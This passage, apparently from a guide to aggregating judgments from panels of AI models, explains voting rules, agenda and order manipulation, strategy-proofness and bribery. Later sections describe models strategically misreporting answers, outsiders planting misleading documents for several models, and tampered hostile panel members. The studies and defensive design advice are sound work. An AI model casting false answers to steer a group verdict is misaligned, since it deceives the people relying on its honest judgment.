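- The Borda count gives y eight points, z seven and x six.

All three rules choose y, but if the supplier withdraws z, they all choose x over y by four votes to three. Removing a losing option can therefore change the winner. Arrow's theorem implies that every non-dictatorial rule that always produces a ranking and follows unanimous preferences has this weakness.

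A supplier that can add and withdraw offers can turn this back into a money pump. Once the company holds y, the supplier withdraws z and charges a fee to swap y for x. It then brings back z, withdraws y, and charges for a swap from x to z. Finally, it brings back y, withdraws x, and charges for a swap from z to y. Each time, the system correctly applies its rule to the available options. Comparing all the options together protects the company only if they are all available at the same time.

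The rules differ in how easily an added option can change the winner. Under Kemeny's rule or ranked pairs, if majorities prefer x to every other option, a new option can't displace x unless a majority prefers it to x. The Borda count lacks this protection. Suppose A and B prefer x to y, and C prefers y to x, so x wins. The supplier of y then adds two worse versions of it, the same deal for €20,000 more and for €40,000 more. A and B rank them last, and C ranks them just below y and above x. The Borda count now gives y seven points and x six, so y wins.

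All three rules never choose an option if every member prefers another one on the list, whereas voting in sequence can. In the earlier example with four settlements, a series of majority votes led the company to pay €120,000 for a deal it could have had for €100,000. When all four settlements are compared at once, Kemeny's rule picks x, the Borda count picks y, and ranked pairs doesn't pick the €120,000 deal however ties are broken.

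Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs usually agree when there are few options, but they can differ when cycles overlap. If a consistent ranking must overturn either one majority with a margin of five votes or two majorities with margins of three each, Kemeny's rule overturns the single majority, because five is less than the combined six, while ranked pairs overturns the other two, because it gives priority to the largest majorities.

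### What does a chair model guarantee?

A chair model can consider the questions together, so the theorems about rules that decide each question separately don't apply to it. Its verdicts can still be inconsistent.

A chair with consistent views can still give inconsistent verdicts if it is told to follow the members when they are unanimous and otherwise use its own judgment. Suppose two members accept only p and the third accepts only q, so all three reject the deal. The chair thinks both conditions hold and would accept it. Because the members disagree about each condition but agree about the deal, the chair reports that both conditions hold and that the company should reject the deal.

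The chair avoids this if it follows its own view on everything, but then the joint verdict is one model's opinion, even if the members' arguments influenced it. The result may also be hard to distinguish from real aggregation, since a fluent reply can mention every member's view without following any of them.

A builder can test for this by giving the chair model the same questions without the members' answers. If its verdicts hardly change, even where most members disagree with it, the panel is adding little. The builder can also shuffle the members' answers among the questions' positions, or remove one member, and see what changes. It is safer to have ordinary code apply one of the rules above and use the chair only to explain the result. Even then, the system should check that the explanation matches the verdicts before sending it.

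### How have different rules performed on AI panels?

Researchers have compared aggregation rules on panels of models mainly by their accuracy on separate questions, but the results still show what a builder gives up by changing the threshold.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied panels that approve code only if every member approves it. Six open models wrote database queries for 82 tasks and then judged the 492 results. The researchers ran each query on ten test databases to check whether it was correct, and tried every panel of one to six judges.

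Single judges varied widely, and some approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Unanimous panels of two or three were slightly better at telling correct queries from incorrect ones. Panels of four or five approved few incorrect queries but rejected more correct ones, because each extra judge could veto a query. The results also depended on which models were on the panel. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so their study can't show whether unanimity is the better rule.

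Majority voting can also hide an important dissent. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave a panel of three models claims to check, with the evidence for and against each. The models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia generally refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered that the evidence refutes the claim, with an average confidence of 96%.

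The panel's majority verdict was one-sided on 28 of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Xu had complete votes for 27 of these. The models were unanimous on 14, so no voting rule could have helped. On the other 13, one model declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

Xu also tried a rule that reports conflicting evidence if any member does:

| | Majority vote | Conflict if any member reports it |
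|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims given a one-sided answer | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Conflicting claims labelled as conflicting | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| One-sided claims answered correctly | 78% | 67% |

The second rule flags more real conflicts but also more false ones. These figures depend on the dataset's own labels, which Xu could not confirm with an independent human review. Still, unlike an ordinary answer, a verdict of "conflicting evidence" may be justified even if only one member has noticed the other side.

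The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on fact checking, code review, mathematics and common misconceptions. They used half the questions to choose a threshold for each panel, based on the relative harm of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting something, and tested it on the other half. This reduced the harm from mistakes by about 16% compared with majority voting. More than four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake, and the rest from allowing for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes.

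Their analysis also gives a reason not to trust unanimity too much. If models respond more similarly to bad cases than to good ones, a unanimous yes can indicate that the same flaw has misled all of them.

Choosing a separate threshold for each question can create new contradictions. Suppose the company requires unanimity to accept that the supplier has complied (p), because a payment depends on it, but a simple majority for the other two questions. Two models accept p, q and r, and the third accepts only q. The system's joint verdict is then that the supplier has not complied but the company should accept the deal (r), a contradiction that majority voting on all three questions would have avoided in this case. A builder who adjusts thresholds for accuracy or cost has to recheck the linked questions.

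### How hard are the results to compute?

Counting votes and working out r from p and q are both quick. The distance-based rule is much harder to compute in general, because the number of possible positions grows so fast with the number of questions or options. A computer can check every set of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, but 300 questions have about 10^90 sets. There are 3.6 million ways to rank ten options and more than two quintillion ways to rank 20.

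Endriss reports that applying the distance-based rule is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A computer could apply the rule quickly if it could consult, just a few times, an imaginary device that answers NP-complete problems instantly. In practice, programs called *satisfiability solvers* do much the same job as this device. They look for a way to make a logical formula true, and they often succeed on large formulas, although some formulas would defeat them.

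Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023), in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, use a version of these programs that accepts two kinds of requirement. The solver must satisfy every *hard* requirement, and gives up *soft* ones only where it has to, keeping the total weight of those it gives up as low as possible. For the seven-model settlement, the builder would enter:

- hard: r holds exactly when p and q both hold
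- soft, weight 3: p (five votes to two)
- soft, weight 3: q (five votes to two)
- soft, weight 1: not r (four votes to three)

The solver drops "not r" at a penalty of 1, and the system accepts the deal. With three models, every weight is 1, so dropping any of the three verdicts carries the same penalty. The builder can detect this tie by running the solver again with a verdict, such as "not r", as a hard requirement. If the lowest total penalty stays the same, that verdict belongs to one of the tied results. Conati and colleagues found that their method could handle much larger problems than an earlier general-purpose program.

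Some issue sets are easier to compute than the worst case. De Haan shows that the distance-based rule is quick to compute when every link involves only two propositions, because the majority verdicts are already consistent. When links have the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows", as those in the settlement do, the distance-based rule is still hard to compute in general, but accepting the strongest majorities first is quick.

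For a typical panel, computing the result will probably take less work than collecting the members' answers on all the linked propositions. Someone also has to specify the links, because the solver can guarantee consistency only with the links it receives. If nobody has specified that r depends on p and q, it will accept the majority's contradictory verdicts. A system that takes questions in ordinary language may need another model to find the links, and that model can also make mistakes.

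### The rules compared

In the table, "open to choice of question" means an opponent may be able to change the system's position by choosing, rewording or repeating questions. "Open to added options" applies to rankings. The table covers only cases with an odd number of consistent members and correct links between the questions. It does not cover what members can gain by misreporting.

| Rule | Consistent | Complete | Equal treatment | Open to choice of question | Open to added options | Cost to compute |
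|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each question | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, they can create a cycle | Low |
| Premise-based | Yes, with independent premises | Yes, if the premises settle everything | Of members only | Not once the builder fixes the premises | Not used for rankings | Low |
| Conclusion-based | Yes | No, gives no reasons | Of members only | Not once the builder fixes the conclusion | Not used for rankings | Low |
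| High threshold | Yes | No | Yes | New questions can require a higher threshold | New options can require a higher threshold | Low, once the builder knows k |
| Distance-based (Kemeny) | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in ties | Yes, including by repetition | Yes, if they create or change a cycle | High in general |
| Most representative member | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in ties | Yes, including by repetition | Yes, even without a cycle | Low |
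| Strongest majorities first (ranked pairs) | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in ties | Yes, but repetition matters only in ties | Yes, if they create or change a cycle | High in general, low for rankings and simple links |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in ties | Used only for rankings | Yes, even without a cycle | Low |
| Chair model | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes | One more model reply |

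## How can a system keep the positions it takes one after another consistent?

Most of the rules in the table need all the linked questions at once, but a working system seldom has them. The company's system got the compliance question in March, the warehouse question in April and the deal question in May. By May people had acted on the first two answers, so it was too late to decide the three questions together.

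The system can still let its earlier verdicts limit its later ones. List calls this a *sequential priority rule*:

1. When a question arrives, the system checks whether its earlier verdicts already settle it.
2. If they do, it gives the answer they imply, however the members would vote.
3. If they don't, the members vote and the system records the majority's answer.

A verdict that contradicts the record can never enter it, so the external position stays consistent. But the position now depends on the order of the questions. On the original panel, majorities accept p (the supplier has complied) and q (the company can do without the warehouse) but reject r (accept the deal):

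| Order | First vote | Second vote | Implied by the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | p: yes | q: yes | r: yes, accept the deal |
| r, p, q | r: no | p: yes | q: no, the company needs the warehouse |
| r, q, p | r: no | q: yes | p: no, the supplier hasn't complied |

Swapping the first two questions changes nothing, so these rows cover all six orders. The result depends on which question comes last, because the system overrules its majority on that question. An opponent therefore saves the question it expects to lose until last, whereas an agenda setter dealing with ranked options saves the option it wants.

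If the system keeps no record of its positions, the supplier and the law firm could both get the answers they want, but with a record only the first to ask does. So in the earlier example, the supplier still gains about €10,000 on average by getting both conditions on the record before anyone asks about the deal.

In *Collective Wisdom*, List describes the same pattern of views in the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, a case he takes from Jon Elster. The Assembly had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. Moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would provide it. Radicals also wanted stability but thought two chambers would have the opposite effect. Reactionaries agreed with the moderates that two chambers would bring stability but didn't want it. The three groups were roughly equal in size. The Assembly voted only on the conclusion and rejected two chambers.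 Elster argues that separate votes on whether stability was desirable and whether two chambers would provide it might have reversed the outcome, if everyone had voted honestly.

### When does the order matter?

List (2002; journal version 2004) shows in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* exactly when the order in which a system considers propositions can determine whether it accepts a given proposition or its negation. This happens if and only if, among the verdicts the system would give on each proposition considered alone, one consistent set implies the given proposition and another consistent set implies its negation.

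If a consistent group of separate verdicts implies r, an opponent can ask about those propositions first. Nothing on the record contradicts them, so the system accepts them all and must then accept r. If another such group implies "not r", asking about that group first gives the opposite result. In the settlement, p and q imply r, while the separate vote on the deal gives "not r".

Twenty propositions can come up in more than two quintillion orders, but a tester doesn't have to try any of them. The tester only needs to take a separate vote on each proposition and check whether the results could all be true together. If they could, and every question got an answer, the order makes no difference.

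List shows that if the system counts members equally and always reaches a verdict on every question, the order of the questions can affect its verdicts even when every member is consistent. Requiring unanimity makes the order irrelevant, but the system then takes no position on anything its members disagree about. A threshold short of unanimity can prevent opposite verdicts, but the order may still affect whether the system reaches a verdict. In the panel of seven from the last section, p and q each had the five votes required, but neither r nor "not r" did. The system therefore takes no position if the supplier asks about the deal first, but says yes if the supplier asks again after the system has accepted both conditions.

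The rule can also overrule a unanimous panel. In List's example, three ministers each want to raise a different two of the three budgets for education, health and defence. Every minister opposes a tax rise but agrees that raising all three budgets would require one. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the tax rise, raises spending on education and health, and has to refuse the increase for defence. If it votes on taxes last, all three increases pass and it has to raise taxes, which every minister opposed.

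A single model in place of the panel may have the same weakness. List describes a person who finds each of these claims plausible when considering it alone:

- Young people should be free to choose their plans after school.
- If they should, compulsory national service isn't justifiable.
- National service reduces crime among the young.
- If it does, it is justifiable.

Someone who starts from freedom can validly conclude that national service is wrong, and someone who starts from crime can just as validly conclude the opposite. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use this model to explain framing effects, in which a person's choice depends on how the problem is presented. Different presentations may bring different background claims to mind first. A supplier could affect a chair model in this way by opening its message with a page about its compliance record, even if it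 asks the model nothing about that record.

### Adding and removing questions

An opponent may also be able to choose which questions the system considers at all. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose board votes on whether prices will rise. Two of the three members think they won't. The chair wants the opposite verdict, so he replaces that question with two others:

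| | Will the economy grow? | Would growth raise prices? | Will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board votes only on the first two questions, and its answers imply that prices will rise. Fixing the order of the questions would not have prevented this, because the board never voted on the question the chair would have lost.

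Dietrich distinguishes three kinds of immunity to this tactic and works out what each requires of a rule whose verdicts are always complete and consistent.

*Basic* immunity means that a proposition gets the same verdict whatever else is on the list. A system has it exactly when it meets two conditions. First, it decides each proposition only by the members' votes on that proposition. Second, however the members vote on a shorter list, they could vote on the propositions added to make a longer one in some way that leaves the earlier verdicts unchanged.

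*Full* immunity also covers verdicts that the system's answers only imply, such as the bank's verdict on prices. The system must then decide even an implied proposition solely by the members' judgments on that proposition. Its rules for different lists must also be compatible when one list uses different words to settle everything that another settles.

*Focal* immunity protects only what every member accepts, directly or by implication. A system that follows its members when they agree on everything has focal immunity if and only if its position always matches the complete view of some member. The rule that adopts the most representative member's view therefore has focal immunity, but the sequential rule does not, because it can lead to the tax increase that every minister opposed.

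Immunity usually requires a dictatorship. If the list contains more than one issue, the only fully immune rules are dictatorships and rules that ignore the members altogether. Among rules that follow the members when they agree on everything, only dictatorships have both basic and focal immunity, unless the list has at most two issues or forms a single scale, like the thresholds for the warehouse's value.

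Basic immunity alone is less demanding, because it forces dictatorship only on issue sets with the two properties that Dokow and Holzman identified, and on smaller sets within them if the system might also face the larger set. The settlement lacks those properties as long as the builder supplies the link between p, q and r. Once outsiders can ask whether the link holds, the settlement becomes part of a larger set that has both properties.

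Dietrich assumes that members' judgments don't change with the list of questions, and notes that there would be further ways to manipulate the outcome if they did. Language models probably break this assumption fairly often, given that Andrews and Sarkar could shift a model's probabilities with a remark about a phone battery. A builder who can't make the rule immune to manipulation can at least limit who may add questions to the record, so that the system can answer a customer's question without using the answer as a premise for later verdicts.

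### Letting the members choose what to revise

When a new vote conflicts with earlier verdicts, the sequential rule always overrides the new vote. List mentions the opposite policy, which follows the latest vote and revises older verdicts to fit. Under that policy, an opponent would save the question it expects to win until last, and the system would still need a way to decide which old verdict to give up.

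List and Pettit describe a procedure that favours neither earlier verdicts nor new ones. The group takes a provisional majority vote, or straw vote, on each new question. If the result is consistent with the earlier verdicts, it stands. If it isn't, the members see the conflict, discuss it and decide whether to revise the new verdict or an earlier one. List and Pettit regard this ability to notice and repair conflicts over time as part of what makes a group an agent.

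For the settlement, this removes much of the influence of question order. Whichever question comes last, the models face the same three majorities, for p, for q and against r. If they judge the conflict on its merits, they should reach the same result in all six orders. But they may hesitate to revise p once the company has paid an invoice because of it, and then the order matters again.

The models can see the conflict and still disagree about how to resolve it. If each votes for the revision that leads to its own view, A wants to accept the deal, B wants to revise q and C wants to revise p, so each option gets one vote. Their second choices may not help either. Suppose A would rather revise q than p, B would rather revise p than accept the deal, and C would rather accept the deal than revise q. Two models then prefer accepting the deal to revising q, two prefer revising q to revising p,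 and two prefer revising p to accepting the deal. The panel has avoided a contradiction, but its majority preferences now form a cycle.

Discussion can break the deadlock if it brings out information the votes don't contain. Perhaps C doubted the supplier's compliance only because it hadn't seen the delivery records, which A had. After reading them, C accepts p, and because it already accepted q, it also accepts the deal. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen defends a deliberative procedure for human groups partly because it encourages members to share information. Moen's other reason, that it leads to the outcomes most acceptable to the members, matters less for models with no stake in the warehouse. If all three models have read the same files, discussion may only give the most assertive one a chance to get its way.

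The procedure also does nothing about questions that nobody asks. If the supplier gets a yes on p and q and then signs the deal with the company's purchasing software, the models never vote on r, so the procedure never detects a conflict.

### From rules to a working system

All of these procedures need a shared record of every joint verdict, offer and refusal, whichever customer or session it came from. This record stops two outsiders from collecting contradictory answers in separate conversations, and it lists the past settlements needed to apply the rule against money pumps. It can also compromise confidentiality, because an outsider who asks the publicly available models the same question and gets a different answer from the system's can guess that an earlier verdict caused the difference.

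The entries also need dates. "The supplier has complied" may be true in March and false in May, so the system should record that the supplier had complied as of March 31. Otherwise it will either repeat an outdated answer or report a conflict that doesn't exist.

Before issuing a new verdict, the system should check it against the whole record, since three verdicts can conflict even when no two of them do. This prevents an opponent from citing contradictory verdicts, as long as the check accounts for how the propositions are linked. The check takes computing time, which grows with the record, and delays the verdict. Suppose the record contains only p, and the supplier asks about q while the law firm asks about r. If both sessions check the same old record, both verdicts can pass even though together they contradict p. The system therefore has to check and record one verdict before it checks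 the next.

A more ambitious check would also poll the members on linked questions that nobody has asked. When the logistics firm asks about q in April, the system would find that the votes on p, q and r conflict. Only p would be public by then, so the system could still either accept the deal or say that the company needs the warehouse. A favours the first option and B the second, so C, which agrees with neither, would have to decide. This is awkward, but better than discovering the conflict in May. The same check would also have exposed the bank chair's maneuver. The extra polling makes every answer slower and more expensive.

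If the owner fixes the order of questions in advance, nobody gains an advantage by asking first. Suppose conditions come before conclusions. When a law firm asks about the deal, the models first vote privately on p and q, and the system works out r from those votes. This is premise-based voting spread over time, and it sometimes accepts deals that most of the models reject. The owner also has to place each new question in the order, and one placed near the top can change the verdicts below it. List points out that some subjects have a natural order, as when constitutional principles come before ordinary laws. A company might put signed contracts first, then facts, then recommendations. Where there is no natural order, an owner who picks one is choosing the system's position, which an opponent would otherwise have chosen by asking first.

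Any record can also hold the system to an early mistake. Suppose three independent models, each right 70% of the time, vote on p in March. Their majority has a 78.4% chance of being right. By September the company has replaced them with models that are each right 90% of the time, whose majority would be right 97.2% of the time. A system that never withdraws anything will keep the March verdict and everything it has derived from it.

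The system needs a rule for withdrawing verdicts. It could reopen a verdict only when there is new evidence or a new set of members, and require more votes to overturn a verdict than to adopt it. This stops an opponent from requesting new votes until it gets the answer it wants. On a panel of three, however, requiring more than a simple majority means requiring unanimity, so a single model can block the correction of a mistake. The system should also record which verdicts it voted on and which it inferred from other verdicts. Otherwise it might withdraw a verdict and go on recommending a deal that depended on it.

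If the system can withdraw its assurances too easily, a supplier will offer less in return for them. But once an offer has been accepted, the company can't cancel the contract by holding another vote. If the contract conflicts with the system's other verdicts, only those verdicts can change.

Requiring new evidence to reopen a verdict is in tension with straw votes, in which a new question is enough. The law firm can exploit straw votes, since it can cast doubt on p just by asking about the deal. A reasonable compromise is to let the members revise a verdict freely until someone has relied on it, and to require new evidence after that.

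## What can a model gain by misreporting, or an outsider by influencing it?

Every procedure so far treats the members' answers as sincere, but some of the rules that keep a system consistent also let a member get the result it wants by answering falsely.

On the original panel, model A accepts p (the supplier has complied), q (the company can do without the warehouse) and r (accept the deal), B accepts only p, and C accepts only q. Under premise-based voting, honest answers lead the system to accept the deal. If B's only objective is to have the deal refused, B can report that the supplier hasn't complied. Only A then votes for p, so the system refuses the deal.

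C can do the same by denying q. Dietrich and List (2007) point out in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* that members like B and C never do worse by voting against both conditions than by voting honestly. If both do so, the system reports that the supplier hasn't complied and that the company needs the warehouse, although honest votes would have produced a two-to-one majority for the opposite on each point. The accounts department may then withhold a payment the company owes, only because two models voted dishonestly to block something else.

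If members care only about the conclusion and vote accordingly, premise-based voting leads to the same decision as a direct vote on the deal, but gives the company false reasons for it. Members who care only about the verdicts on the conditions have no reason to lie under premise-based voting.

The distance-based rule has a similar weakness. Suppose the builder breaks the three-way tie on this panel in favour of accepting the deal. If B copies C's answers, the majority verdicts are that the supplier hasn't complied, that the company can do without the warehouse and that it should refuse the deal. Those verdicts are consistent, so the rule adopts them, and the decision matches B's true answer on the deal.

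### Which rules leave nothing to gain?

Dietrich and List call a rule *manipulable* if a member that disagrees with a joint verdict could sometimes bring it into line with its own judgment by changing its answers. They prove that a rule which accepts every consistent and complete profile is safe from this exactly when it has two properties:

- The verdict on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition.
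- An extra vote for a proposition never turns its acceptance into rejection.

Majority voting on each question has both properties, so members can't game it, even though it produced the contradiction. They also can't game high thresholds or a single vote on the deal. Most of the rules they can game secure consistency by letting votes on one question affect the verdict on another.

Their main theorem covers systems whose verdicts must also be complete and consistent. If chains of inference connect every proposition in the issue set to every other, and the system could accept or reject each proposition depending on the votes, the only rules that members can't manipulate are dictatorships.

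The theorem applies to the settlement if the models also vote on the link between p, q and r. If the builder supplies the link as an instruction, the one exception is the rule that accepts a proposition only when every model accepts it. Under this rule, verdicts on the settlement stay consistent and no model can gain by misreporting.

The theorem is the counterpart of a result about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Their theorem concerns rules that take voters' rankings and always pick one winner. If three or more options can win and voters may hold any rankings, only a dictatorship ensures that nobody can ever gain from a false ballot. When Dietrich and List apply their theorem to rankings, it covers rules that produce a whole collective ranking, as Arrow's theorem does, rather than just a winner.

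### What do the members want?

Manipulability concerns the opportunity to manipulate. Whether a member would use that opportunity depends on its aims, which a list of its judgments doesn't reveal. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but doesn't want the group to conclude this, because a tax would follow. Such an owner might lie even as a dictator, whose judgments alone determine the group's.

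Dietrich and List therefore assume that if one joint position agrees with a member's own judgments wherever a second does, and perhaps elsewhere too, the member never prefers the second. For such members, a rule gives nobody a reason to lie exactly when it gives nobody the opportunity. The assumption suits members who want the group's judgments to be right and believe their own are.

Such a member may still lie about one question to win others. Endriss gives an abstract example that fits a dispute over a delivery. The company is due a refund if the goods were late or incomplete, and a replacement if they were late or damaged. Three models vote on the facts:

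| | Late | Incomplete | Damaged | Refund | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Model 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Verdict if all are honest | no | no | no | no | no |
| Verdict if model 3 reports "late" | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

If model 3 votes honestly, four of the five verdicts differ from its own judgments. If it falsely reports that the goods were late, only three do, so a model whose goal is to have as many verdicts as possible match its own judgments will lie. Endriss adds that working out whether a useful lie exists can be very hard in the worst case, when the formulas are large. It is easy in this example, which has only three facts and two conclusions.

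List suggests that people might stay honest in open discussion because others may catch them lying and because talking together may make them think more about the group's interests. He leaves open how reliable either reason is. A builder can also ask each member about the supplier's compliance without mentioning the deal. A member that doesn't know what depends on its answer has little information for deciding how to misreport.

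### Do language models cast false ballots?

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether a model can gain by misreporting its preferences in a vote. The model receives a ranking to treat as its own preferences, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties, then casts a ballot. Because there are at most five options, a computer can try every possible ballot and check whether the model found one that gets it a better winner than an honest ballot would.

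The test has 600 elections under five rules, which are plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and a rule that counts head-to-head wins. In only half of the elections can the model get a winner it prefers by casting a false ballot. The prompts tell the model to vote according to its true preferences, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert on voting.

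The paper plans runs on four model configurations but reports no language model's score, only the baselines for judging one:

| | Finds a profitable false ballot when one exists | Votes falsely when nothing can be gained |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% |
| Random ballot | 22% | 93% |
| Perfect strategist | 100% | 0% |

It is still unclear whether current models vote strategically in these elections. A score of 15%, for example, would be hard to interpret by itself, because the model might be honest most of the time or might be trying to cheat and failing. The second column helps distinguish these cases. For a panel, the prompts that ask for honesty would give the most informative results, since a model that votes falsely there would be doing so without being told to.

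The choice of voting rule may matter too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study that trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, and instant-runoff voting was hard. A random ballot, however, succeeds more often under instant runoff (30% of the time) than under Borda (13%). None of these elections involves linked judgments, so even a full set of scores wouldn't show whether B would lie about the supplier.

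More fundamentally, B has no warehouse, and a member with no stake in the outcome has no reason to misreport. A model that is only asked for its best judgment usually has no stake, but builders can give it one by accident. If the prompt tells one member to act as the company's risk officer and keep the company out of bad deals, that member now has an aim, and a false answer about compliance would serve it.

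It would also be hard to tell such a lie from an honest mistake. A model that judges the deal to be bad may come to doubt the supplier's compliance for that reason, and it would then give the same answer as a model that was lying. A tester could ask about compliance once by itself and once alongside the deal. If the answer repeatedly changes in the direction that suits the model's view of the deal, the builder has a problem whether the model is lying or mistaken.

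### How to bribe a committee for almost nothing

An outsider may care about the outcome even if the members don't. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that corrupting a committee can be much cheaper than corrupting one person, even though there are more people to pay, if the outsider can pay more for a vote that turns out to be decisive.

Dal Bó's 2004 draft of the paper describes three neighbours who own a green area together and decide by majority whether to sell it to a developer. Suppose the sale would cost each of them the equivalent of €10,000. The developer promises each neighbour €1 for voting yes, plus €10,000 if that vote is pivotal, meaning that the sale would have failed without it. Each neighbour then faces these results:

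| How the other two vote | If I vote no | If I vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | €0 | +€1 |
| One yes, one no | €0 | +€1 |
| Both yes | −€10,000 | −€9,999 |

Voting yes is €1 better in every row, so all three vote yes. The sale passes three to nothing, so no single vote was pivotal. The developer keeps every promise and pays €3 for a decision that costs the neighbours €30,000. If one neighbour decided alone, the developer would have to pay at least €10,000 for the same decision.

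Talking it over doesn't help the neighbours unless they sign a binding contract, because without one each still does better by voting yes, whatever the others have agreed. Requiring unanimity does help, because the sale then needs every vote and the developer has to pay all three neighbours in full. Dal Bó also considers letting the committee switch to unanimity by a secret vote once it has heard the offers. This prevents an outsider from buying the decision for nothing. If any one member can force the switch, the outsider also can't buy a decision that harms the members more than it benefits the outsider.

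Secret voting also blocks the trick. A developer who can't see individual votes can't reward a pivotal one, and can only promise payments that depend on the sale going through. To be sure of winning, the developer must then cover two neighbours' losses, or about €20,000. Publishing the vote totals gives the developer back some of the advantage, but the schemes that exploit the totals are complicated and easier to disrupt.

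Secrecy has a drawback when members answer to someone for their votes. A legislator who votes for a bad bill in public may lose the next election, so an outsider buying that vote has to pay the legislator for that risk as well. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is best where members mainly care about the decision itself, as in general elections, and that open voting can be better in legislatures.

A language model on a panel has no use for the €1 and loses nothing when the company makes a bad deal, so an offer that balances a gain against a loss gives it no incentive. The builder can also keep outsiders' messages from the members, or pass on only the facts they need. The idea of a pivotal vote still applies to models, but the reason the bribe is cheap does not.

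### Persuading several models at once

An outsider who can't pay a model can still try to persuade it, or plant false information in the material it reads. On a divided panel, a small change may be enough to alter the result. When the system votes on the conditions for the settlement, A and B are each pivotal on p, and A and C are each pivotal on q, so a law firm that wants the company to refuse the deal has to change only one of those four answers.

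A developer who bribes neighbours pays each one separately, but a misleading document that all the members read takes no more effort to write for nine models than for one. If the models share errors, a document that misleads one may also mislead the others. The table assumes that the document misleads each model 30% of the time, and compares independent models with models correlated at 0.39, the figure used earlier for the panel of nine.

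| | Majority of three misled | Majority of nine misled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 22% | 10% |
| Correlated models | 25% | 18% |

Going from three models to nine cuts the risk of a wrong answer by more than half if the models' errors are independent, but by less than a third if they are as correlated as on ordinary classification questions. The correlation could well be higher for deliberately misleading documents, since a document that misleads one model was probably written to mislead models. If a document misleads each model more than half the time, adding independent models makes a wrong answer more likely.

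### When a member is hostile throughout

The worst case is a member that always works against the right answer, perhaps because someone has tampered with it. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, October 2026) measured how such a member affects councils of three models that discuss a question before the system combines their answers. The models checked 1,500 claims, with three runs per claim.

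Stan and Napoletano compared simple majority voting with rules that weight each member by its past record, which the system learns from about 25 questions with known answers. The simpler of these rules learns how often each member is right. The fuller one also learns which wrong answers it tends to give. The table shows how often each rule reached the right answer:

| | No hostile member | One of three | Two of three |
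|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73% | 57% | 37% |
| Weighted by how often each member is right | 75% | 79% | 73% |
| Weighted by each member's pattern of errors | 76% | 81% | 89% |

The last row rises because a reliably wrong member is informative. In the basic version of the rule, a member's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A member that is right 55% of the time gets a weight of 0.20, while one that is right 24% of the time gets −1.15, so its vote for yes counts as evidence for no. If two hostile members with this negative weight vote yes and the honest one votes no, the system answers no.

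The study's chair design, in which a stronger model reads all the members' arguments and writes the answer, did not provide the same protection. Its accuracy fell from 72% to 56% with one hostile member and to 48% with two, although nobody had tampered with the chair. The chair judges each argument afresh and has no record of which members have been wrong before.

Discussion also let hostile members do more damage, because honest members sometimes gave up correct answers when challenged. With two hostile members, the simpler weighted rule was right 93% of the time when it used only the answers members gave before the discussion, and 74% when it used the whole exchange. A builder who expects hostile members should therefore record each member's answer before that member sees any others.

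Tie-breaking affected accuracy more than Stan and Napoletano had expected. On a set of medical questions with two hostile members in the group, another rule in the comparison gave its top two answers equal scores in up to 22% of cases. The program at first broke these ties alphabetically, which happened to favour the hostile members' answers. Breaking them at random raised that rule's accuracy from 64% to about 75%.

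Weighting by record needs questions with known answers, and it assumes that a member will keep behaving as it did while the system was learning its record. A member that turns hostile afterwards keeps its good weight until the builder measures it again. A negative weight also breaks one of Dietrich and List's two conditions, because an extra yes vote can turn the group's answer from yes to no. A member that knew its vote counted in reverse could get its preferred outcome by voting against it.

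Weighting also doesn't remove the original contradiction. Any two of the study's three honest models outweigh the third, so if the three answered as A, B and C did, a weighted vote on each question would still accept both conditions and reject the deal.
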